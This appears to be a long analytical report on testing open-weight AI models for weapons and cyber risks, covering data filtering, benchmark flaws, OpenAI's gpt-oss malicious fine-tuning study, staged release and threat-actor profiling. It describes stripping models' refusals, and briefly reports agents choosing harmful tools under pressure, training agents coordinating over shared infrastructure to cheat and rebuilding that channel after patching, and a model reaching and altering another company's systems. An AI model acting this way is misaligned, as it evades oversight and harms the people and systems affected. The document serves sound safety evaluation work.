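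In *Deep Ignorance*, the UK AI Security Institute filtering research mentioned earlier, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving hazardous material out of the training data from the start. They used WMDP's restricted papers to build a list of 6,178 technical terms. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI model, also trained on the WMDP papers, reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back the ones it judged harmless. Even the most computationally demanding filtering setup added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

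The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. On biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 35%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the strictly filtered model scored 24%, no better than chance, compared with 36% for the unfiltered model. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

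O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of retraining can probably run thousands, and the researchers expect the shortage of good data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's restricted papers could help an attacker get past that obstacle, because the collection a defender uses to decide what to remove can also be used to put it back. Restricting the collection makes sense even though every paper in it is public, since choosing the papers took the most effort. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out for similar reasons.

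Filtering also failed when the team gave a filtered model a relevant passage, which the model could use to answer. Adding a second defence after training prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both retrained and given the text. This matters because AI agents can now search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, so the model might add little.

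The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models, and WMDP was used both to guide the filter and to test whether it worked. The results therefore show only that filtering removes what WMDP measures. If the catalogue omits some kind of dangerous biology, the filter may leave it in, and the test won't reveal the mistake.

### Shortcuts, leaks and high scores

The right answer to the forgery question is the longest option, a flaw it shares with much of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three models the options without the questions, and each got between 50% and 55% right. All three correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 public biology questions this way.

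These shortcuts change the meaning of the Llama results. The smallest model's 57% is barely above what larger models scored without reading the questions. If a model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer, and is right 46% of the time when it does so, a score of 57% means it knows only about 20% of the answers, not 43%. By the same calculation, the largest model's 85% means it knows about 72%. This rough arithmetic suggests that raw scores overstate what small models know and understate how much knowledge grows with size.

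Leakage is harder to measure. The questions have been public since March 2024, so later models may have been trained on them. Many also came from open papers that were probably in the training data. Li and colleagues suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training ended. Leaked answers don't explain the guessing results, however, because the model that scored highest of the three without the questions reportedly had no training data later than December 2023.

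A leak makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is, which for a hazard test is an error on the cautious side. It is more worrying that a developer could train a model to fail the published questions while leaving most of the underlying knowledge intact, because the low score would falsely reassure people. Private questions, like the 122 that Li and colleagues held back, would help expose this.

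The other problem is that models already score high on the biology questions. GPT-4 got 82% right in the original paper. In July 2025 tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the largest Llama and Qwen models, both from 2024, got 85% and 84%. Much stronger open models are now available, so the biology questions can do little to rank the leaders. The cyber security questions left more room for improvement, with the same two models scoring 62% and 63%. A test that is too easy for ranking can still help developers check whether filtering removed knowledge, because a filtered model's score at chance is some evidence of removal however high the leaders score.

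### From knowledge to action

Even with these repairs, WMDP would not show what a model does with its knowledge, because its questions are short and separate, while an attack is a long series of connected tasks. Two later projects try to come closer to testing what a model does.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model chooses to do when it has the means to cause harm. It gives an AI agent a task and two simulated tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool keeps returning errors, and messages put the agent under pressure, for instance from a deadline or a shortage of money. The full set has 5,874 such tasks in biology, chemistry, cyber security and self-proliferation. The categories of dangerous capability for biology and chemistry come from the WMDP question set.

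Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded innocent, even though the description and warnings were the same. Both models have since been replaced, so the scores are out of date. But the effect of the name is a good reason to distrust tests that clearly label the dangerous option.

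Sehwag and colleagues treat the agent itself as the source of the threat, so their results are more relevant to loss of control than to misuse by someone who has downloaded a model. The harmful tools are simulated, so a model's choice of one doesn't show that it could do the same thing without the tool.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the focus on human misuse and divides it into three stages. It measures what a model knows, how well it resists repeated attempts to bypass its safeguards, and how usable its harmful answers are. The knowledge test is still multiple-choice, but it uses item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. This should help distinguish between strong models, although it can't fix a question whose answer has leaked.

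The team tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological risks. Knowledge rose within every model family. Resistance improved in only some families, and the harmful answers that got through did not become less severe. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and the more resistant ones weren't necessarily less harmful when they complied.

Jin and colleagues decline to combine the stages into one number, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two of theirs, compliance and the WMDP score. The difference matters less for an open-weight model, because once an attacker has removed the refusals, compliance is close to 100% and the product is close to the WMDP score. The product does not show whether the answers would be useful, which the third stage of FUSE is meant to measure.

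That stage needs better scoring before anyone uses it to set a capability threshold. Three human experts agreed closely about how harmful the answers were, but the AI judge scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did, so Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. They also tested models through commercial services, one of which dropped as many as 78.6% of requests without notice. For an open-weight model, an evaluator would have to repeat the harm test on the weights after removing the safeguards.

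## OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b without its safeguards and used the results to decide whether to release it. Its researchers removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. The model is the larger of two text-only, open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has about 117 billion parameters but fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so an attacker wouldn't need a data centre to run it.

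### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI assesses its models under a published policy called the Preparedness Framework. The framework covers three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical.

A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. In self-improvement, it means helping OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

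Evaluators have to translate these descriptions into test scores. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for particular tests, often the score of a strong human expert, and then makes an overall judgement. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence.

The released version of gpt-oss-120b fell short of the indicative thresholds in all three categories, but that result is weak evidence about the risks of an open-weight model. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI deliberately retrained the model, it scored above 20%, which the company gives as an approximate expert score. Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by counting refusals. OpenAI criticizes this practice because a determined attacker will modify the model first.

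### Training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High capability by training it further, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The imagined attacker is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and has at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a model as good from scratch.

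OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for cyber security. The biology version practised using a web browser and learned from specialist material, including the public biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, which Li and colleagues had published to measure hazardous knowledge. OpenAI made this version hazardous on purpose and never released it.

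OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into purpose-built systems to find a hidden piece of text. It did not train a version for self-improvement, because it thought the model was far from the High threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers then tested the modified models. Most of the biology tests use harmless proxy questions, as WMDP does. One covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model must identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench does the same with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. For cyber security, OpenAI used professional-level challenges and five simulated networks.

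OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models, mainly its own o3, and with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

| Test | Human experts | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |
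| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |
| Professional cyber challenges | Not measured | – | 3 points below | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, no hints | Not measured | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

The expert figures mix two kinds of score. The 80% is the score of the experts' consensus answers, while the 36.4% is the score of an expert who did better than four fifths of the group. OpenAI describes the 54% as the first kind in the model card and as the second kind in the paper. The two documents also report slightly different results because the paper used a near-final version of the model. In the model card, for example, o3 also comes first on tacit knowledge.

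The extra training raised several biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using the browser. It made little difference to the cybersecurity scores. The original model never refused on those tests, and the retrained one didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. It failed mainly through ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

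### From the scores to the release

OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that the modified gpt-oss was below High, since it was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It also argued that the release would add little to the existing risk because other open models already scored about as well in biology. The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High. OpenAI says only that the findings "contributed to" its decision.

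The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was close to High in biology. METR (2025), an outside reviewer for OpenAI that evaluates dangerous capabilities, points out that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so OpenAI's case depended heavily on one test of 108 questions. o3 later fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench too, which strengthened that case. But on four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology.

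It is also unclear whether o3's rating applies to an open model. OpenAI told METR that it classifies models through "a holistic process" that considers available safeguards as well as test results. If o3's safeguards helped keep its rating below High, the rating is a poor guide to gpt-oss, whose users can remove safeguards. The comparison is valid if the rating reflected capability alone, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its criteria for outsiders to tell whether it did.

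### Did OpenAI match a determined attacker?

OpenAI was in some ways better equipped than most attackers would be, because it used its own training system and specialist data that a novice probably couldn't have assembled. It also tried several other ways of improving the cyber results, but none added more than four percentage points.

In other ways, OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could do. It acknowledges that its training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. It gave the model only simple tools, although other researchers have improved results by dividing work among several AI agents. It also didn't restore the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data.

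OpenAI suggests that restoring such material might not help an attacker much. It had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two performed about equally well in biology. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI didn't try restoring the material. The comparison also shows that halving the data was a weak safeguard, whereas the much stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested did reduce their models' knowledge.

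Repeated attempts could make up for some of the model's lack of skill. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional cyber challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

METR also gives an example of a plausible route to misuse that the imagined attacker does not represent. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publish the improved weights. Malicious users could download them without having the start-up's money or skill. OpenAI placed this case outside the scope of the review, although letting anyone modify and share a model directly makes it possible.

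The test also reflects what OpenAI could do in mid-2025. An attacker can combine the same weights with training methods and agent software that appeared later, so the model's worst case may have risen since the test. Stronger open models may also have made gpt-oss less attractive to attackers, as has probably happened in cyber security, which would reduce its marginal risk.

### Were the comparisons fair?

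OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested the other open models largely as their developers had released them. This difference mostly errs on the side of caution. Malicious training would presumably have raised the other models' scores too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the danger gpt-oss adds. OpenAI also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other unmodified open models. On most biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

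Models with equal scores can still pose different risks, because one may be easier to retrain or cheaper to run. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't account for these differences, which could matter for a model that needs only one graphics processor.

The TroubleshootingBench result is the one that counts against the marginal argument. The test is designed to capture experience that isn't available online, and even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other open models on it by a statistically significant margin. Statistical significance doesn't show that the difference would matter to an attacker, but the result explains why OpenAI says that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability, rather than none.

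The argument about marginal risk also depended on timing. OpenAI's main open comparison was initially DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing before those two releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

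### When small steps add up

Imprecise test scores make the "boiling frog" problem harder to notice. Suppose experts score 54% on a test, the best open model scores 40%, and each new open model scores three points more than the last. If the margin of error is several points, no release looks clearly better than the one before it. But the fifth new model scores 55%, above the experts, even though each developer could truthfully report that its model was close to existing ones.

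OpenAI itself warns that a series of open releases could move the frontier to High or Critical capability without any obvious jump, and recommends considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Its own procedure considers both, because it uses High as a fixed limit. In the example, a limit set at the experts' score would stop the fifth release even though the marginal test would allow it.

One developer can't enforce a fixed limit on the others. If a competitor publishes a model that scores 55% despite the limit, a second model with the same score adds little risk, and withholding it gives up the benefits of openness. The limit is still worth keeping, because if it lapsed whenever one developer crossed it, the least cautious company would set the standard for everyone else.

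OpenAI expects that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. It says that developers will then need better ways to stop users from retraining models for harm, and that society will need stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent.

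Some of the advice substantially improved the tests. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added training material closer to what ProtocolQA measures, included TroubleshootingBench, and separated refusals from genuine failures in its results.

OpenAI explains why it rejected three of the urgent recommendations. It declined to rerun every test with a method that generates several answers and keeps the best, because it expected little gain. It rejected a reviewer's suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because no other test gave the same information. It also declined to calculate how far open models could replace closed models that refuse, because closed models seldom refused the harmless proxy questions.

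The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR and the other reviewers initially worked from a draft, a description of the training data and results from a modified o4-mini, though METR later read the published paper. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked for a review of its methods because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such work. That explanation is reasonable, but the most important result, that gpt-oss did not reach High after malicious training, rests on an experiment that only OpenAI ran.

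METR's main unresolved complaint is about the thresholds for High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI eventually replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set in advance, but it didn't share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR therefore counts this urgent recommendation as only partially addressed. It counts the other five it made as implemented.

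OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison of OpenAI's response on the thresholds in the draft and final paper, saying drafts are confidential. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, which is believable given how direct its published criticism is. But readers can't see how OpenAI's description of its criteria changed.

### What OpenAI disclosed and who benefited

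OpenAI published its general approach, its assumptions about the attacker, the tests, the comparison models, many of the results and a frank list of weaknesses. It withheld the modified models, the detailed training procedure, its own specialist datasets and the thresholds for High capability.

OpenAI considered whether the paper might help attackers and judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk, because the paper gave only high-level details. This seems right for the removal of refusals. "Uncensored" versions of other open models were already easy to find, so the paper revealed little that an attacker didn't know. An attacker could learn something from reading which approaches had failed, particularly in cyber security, but defenders can also learn from this where the danger is lower.

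The comparison of named open models is a small ranking, and it could create an attention hazard by showing which model scores best on which biology test. The hazard is probably slight, because no open model consistently came first and many of the differences were within the margin of error. It would be greater if one model scored far above the rest. There is no direct evidence on whether anyone used the paper for harm.

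Critics gained much more, because they can see that OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, and that its tests leave out attackers with much larger budgets and cover only some of the relevant skills. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, later accepted OpenAI's paper, and other developers can adapt its method. Thorough assessment of open models remains rare, as Paskov and colleagues found across 37 model families.

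Withholding the thresholds is harder to defend than withholding the modified models. An attacker could use the modified models directly, but would learn almost nothing about how to cause harm from a rule such as "High means beating the experts on all four tests." Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to each new model. Keeping them secret doesn't remove the temptation to train models to score just below them, because the developer already knows what they are. METR proposes a workable compromise in which the company shares concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

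### Inkling and the world outside the model

A year later, Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, faced the same decision over its open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released the full weights of its Inkling model in July but planned to hold back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until after testing. It had released the Inkling-Small weights too by the end of the month.

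Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of assessment for Inkling: internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a retraining study meant to reveal worst-case capabilities. The outside testers worked directly with Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI examined weapons and cyber risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. OpenAI had SecureBio test gpt-oss in biology, but Inkling's outside testing covered a wider range of harms. Thinking Machines' model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, adds that the weapons and cyber assessment included versions with suppressed refusals.

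Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Inkling's results in the company's internal tests were similar to those of existing open models, and the company said at launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. It did not rely on similar scores alone, but also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. OpenAI had left similar differences between models unmeasured.

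Small steps can also add up through training data, which comparisons of scores don't measure. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. An open release can therefore help the next developer build a model as well as raise the baseline for judging it. An assessment of Kimi's marginal risk at its release would be unlikely to include that later contribution.

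The larger difference from OpenAI's approach is that Thinking Machines also considers whether the world is ready for a model. It argues that a safe release depends partly on whether organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have developed good defensive tools. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Such a model could help defenders repair software, or help attackers exploit the flaws before they are fixed.

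The release decision therefore depends on changing conditions as well as on the model. If enough organisations have repaired their software, a model that was too dangerous in January might be acceptable in December. But defenders need access to capable models to prepare, and widening access also admits more potential attackers. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, for instance by first letting people use or customise a model on monitored servers and by giving vetted defenders access. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

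The proposal addresses a weakness in OpenAI's reasoning, since two models with identical scores can do different amounts of harm depending on the defences in place. But readiness is much harder to measure than a test score, and a company eager to release a model could easily persuade itself that the world is ready. Thinking Machines concedes that it hasn't worked out the whole path. If defences turn out to be weaker than expected after the final stage, the company can't go back to monitored access.

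Worst-case testing also needs more work. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites research on how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. OpenAI's study estimated the danger from one kind of well-funded attacker. Measuring the danger at several levels of effort would show developers whether gpt-oss appeared safe only because the study's attacker stopped too soon.

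## RAND's review of 37 open-weight model families

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested open-weight models with refusals suppressed. Paskov and colleagues reviewed how other developers test theirs. They argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones. They propose four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, which they call "proportional evaluation". Of the 37 model families they reviewed, released from 2025 through April 2026, one met all four practices and most met none.

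"Most" of 37 means at least 19, so at most 17 families met some of the practices but not all. A family that met none may still have had other safety tests, because a developer can test an open model thoroughly as though it were closed. Outside reviewers also can't credit tests that a developer doesn't disclose. The count treats a family of weak models the same as one near the frontier, so it shows how rare the practices are but not how much danger went unexamined. The review period ended before Thinking Machines released Inkling.

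Casper and colleagues similarly found that most technical reports on open models leave out tests of deliberately modified versions. gpt-oss was the only case they knew of in which a developer had reported such tests before release. The two papers applied different standards, so this doesn't show that gpt-oss was the one family that met RAND's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls worst-case testing uncommon, but it cites Paskov and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate count. It adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate rigorously what a model might do after realistic tampering.

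### What a model card leaves out

A model card is a document that usually accompanies a model's release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes model cards as the main way developers disclose a model's capabilities, limitations, safety tests and safeguards. There is no widely used standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, so the detail varies a great deal. For instance, Casper and colleagues complain that cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out. This omission makes it hard to tell why filtering succeeded in the UK AI Security Institute's research but did little for gpt-oss.

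Most public data on model safety comes from developers, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For open models, developers have usually reported a refusal rate, which can be misleading on its own.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge | 80% | 35% |
| Harmful requests answered, safeguards on | 2% | 20% |
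| Harmful requests answered, safeguards removed | 95% | 95% |

A model card that reports only the middle row makes model A look ten times safer than model B. Once someone removes the safeguards, both models answer nearly everything, but A's answers are much more likely to be right. B scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The largest Llama model showed the same pattern in the safety-gap tests.

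The middle row is still worth publishing, because most people who use an open model don't want to modify it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that filters help prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build into their products, even if users can switch them off. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that a company hosting an open model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Results with the safeguards on are useful to that company, though whoever decides on the release can learn more from results without them.

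*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a fuller template for model cards. Developers would state whether they repeated their safety tests after adding synthetic data or after distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They would also give the size of the test set, say whether a person or an AI model judged the answers, and report how often attempts to bypass the safeguards succeeded. The template also includes warnings for anyone who builds on the model, for example that its safety properties don't automatically carry over to modified versions.

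This would help a company choose a model to adapt. For a release decision, though, a score for what the model can do without its safeguards is much more informative than a ticked box confirming that users can remove them.

### The argument for testing before release

The argument starts from the fact that an open-weight release can't be reversed, which NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, acknowledged in 2024. This is also true of harmless models, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a test, though it does make mistakes more serious.

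The second premise is that users can remove the safeguards, and the evidence for it is now very strong. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers there and at FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could tamper with every one. An attacker may not need to remove the safeguards, because people already share versions made for harm. Casper's 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The danger of a release therefore depends mainly on what the model can do.

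The third premise is that the developer holds the best evidence at the time of the decision. Before release, only the developer has the weights, and it knows the most about the training data. It also has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, which is a good reason to bring in outside testers but no reason to skip the tests. After release, outsiders may well learn more than the developer did. Tse and colleagues count this as a benefit of openness, because independent testers can then use the same tools as real attackers, but nothing those testers find can reverse the decision.

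These premises support testing a model before release and without its safeguards, but only if the results could change what the developer does. Advocates seldom state this fourth premise. If a company intends to publish the weights regardless of the results, the test may warn other people but can't prevent the harm. A developer should therefore decide before testing which results would delay or stop the release.

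Tse and colleagues restrict their framework to open models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match those of frontier models, partly to avoid burdening hobbyists and other developers. They would start testing these models at a lower level of capability than closed ones, which seems right because a closed model's safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk.

Supporters of open release can accept all this and still point to its benefits. Open weights let people study a model's inner workings, run it on site when data is too sensitive to send elsewhere, and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* recommends that American companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, the companies would get antitrust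 protection when they cooperate on security.

### Is testing pointless if safeguards come off?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the common claim that safety controls are pointless for open models because bad actors will use modified versions. He argues that people can strip safety features from closed models too, so the risk of removal doesn't justify leaving them out. He also objects that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that public weights are no reason to exempt the newer model from testing.

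His reply defends safeguards better than it defends testing. A more direct answer is that the objection confuses two kinds of test. Removing a model's refusals makes a test worthless if it measures only how often the model refuses. A test of what the model can do without refusals still applies to the version an attacker would use. MacCarthy cites a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the model did not refuse, but only a capability test could establish whether the answer was any good.

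### Who pays?

The cost objection is more serious, because a rule that required every developer to do retraining on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss study would favour the largest companies, which mostly keep their best models closed.

*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden. One way to do that is to start with cheap tests. A small developer could run a public question set such as WMDP on its model and stop if the score is close to chance. It would need to pay for malicious retraining only if its model came near the level of models that already worry experts. A developer that makes minor changes to someone else's open model could rely on the original developer's worst-case test.

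This doesn't remove the problem, because a small developer can build a dangerous model, particularly in biology. Exempting small developers altogether would leave out some of the tools that most need checking. It would be better to exempt weak models and have governments or shared testing centres pay to test the rest.

### Thousands of versions

People will modify a popular open model in thousands of ways, and its developer can't test every version. It can instead test one version that it has made as dangerous as a capable attacker could, since most other versions should be less dangerous.

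The lorry comparison fails in one respect, because nobody knows how capable the most dangerous variant of a model could be, and later training methods and software can make it more capable. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing a range of possible variants, which helps check whether the supposed worst case is the worst. Anyone whose modification adds a good deal of relevant knowledge, such as the biology start-up in METR's example, should test the modified model before sharing it.

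That rule will be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass between many people and across several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. A worst-case test by the first developer is still the protection that takes the least effort, since one test covers many later versions.

### Dangers that aren't on the list

A catalogue directs attention to the dangers its authors thought of. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what it may miss. OpenAI was testing cyber capabilities, which are on every list. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that models in training had already used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but agents recreated the communication channel within days.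 A score for breaking into systems wouldn't have captured that behaviour.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that openness lets a broad community of researchers find vulnerabilities and develop protections. The point is sound, since thousands of outsiders will probably notice things that a company's own team missed, though Nvidia has an obvious interest because open models run on its chips. But malicious users receive the weights on the same day as the researchers. Staged release is a reasonable compromise because it gives outsiders time to explore the model before the weights are public.

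The objection is therefore a good reason to add open-ended testing to a catalogue, but not to drop the catalogue, because ignoring known dangers doesn't make an evaluator more likely to find unknown ones.

### Tests can show danger but not safety

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but not that it is safe. Developers have the same problem. After extensively testing Claude Opus 4.6 that month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

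Suppose evaluators try a harmful task 300 times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If attackers made 10,000 attempts with a model that succeeded 0.5% of the time, they would succeed about 50 times.

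Even that calculation assumes that attackers use the same methods as the evaluators. A new method could raise the success rate, and evaluators would not discover this no matter how often they repeated the old one.

Krueger's point is correct, so a developer shouldn't describe a model as safe because it passed. The developer can honestly report only that a particular kind of attacker, with a particular budget and set of tools, didn't get the model to do a particular thing. The test is still worth running before an irreversible decision, because it can detect danger even though it can't prove safety.

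### Naming the attacker

Developers often describe the attacker they assume only vaguely. When Meta assessed its open-weight Code World Model, it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, so it didn't test malicious retraining. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a large computing budget. Differences between the two assessments may therefore reflect the assumed attackers as well as the models.

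Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker, using six attributes, before they start an evaluation. Medical researchers use pre-analysis plans for a similar purpose, committing to their methods before they see the data. A developer that had to describe the attacker first couldn't decide after a worrying result that only an unrealistically skilled attacker could have produced it.

The table applies Zhang's attributes to two invented attackers who want to extort money from companies by breaking into their networks.

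| Attribute | Lone beginner | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can run a downloaded model but not retrain it | Can retrain a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Little experience of hacking | Years of experience |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Ten people with separate roles |
| Operational infrastructure | One laptop | Its own servers and ways of moving money |
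| Financial capacity | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Time horizon | One month | Two years |

Evaluators might assess the risk from the beginner by measuring how much more inexperienced testers achieve with a model than without it. They would assess the risk from the group by retraining the model extensively and comparing the results with what professional criminals can already do. The model might help the beginner more but be more dangerous if the group used it.

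Profiles like these are useful, but a beginner who can't retrain an open-weight model can download one that somebody else has retrained. Meta's assumption that the malicious user lacks expertise therefore doesn't justify leaving out malicious retraining. Evaluators should test the beginner's case with a model whose safeguards an expert has already removed, since thousands of such models are available.

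The taxonomy covers cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang leaves the level of acceptable risk to future work, a large omission for anyone deciding whether to release a model. A precise profile also doesn't show that anyone matching it exists or wants to cause harm. But when developers state their assumptions, critics can at least dispute them.

### Testing the whole path to harm

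Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, makes a related proposal for frontier models in general. His "gate" is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and his "ladder" is the money, skill, equipment and other resources the actor can use to reach it. An AI model may supply some of the resources the actor lacks. Musheno considers a capability dangerous if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

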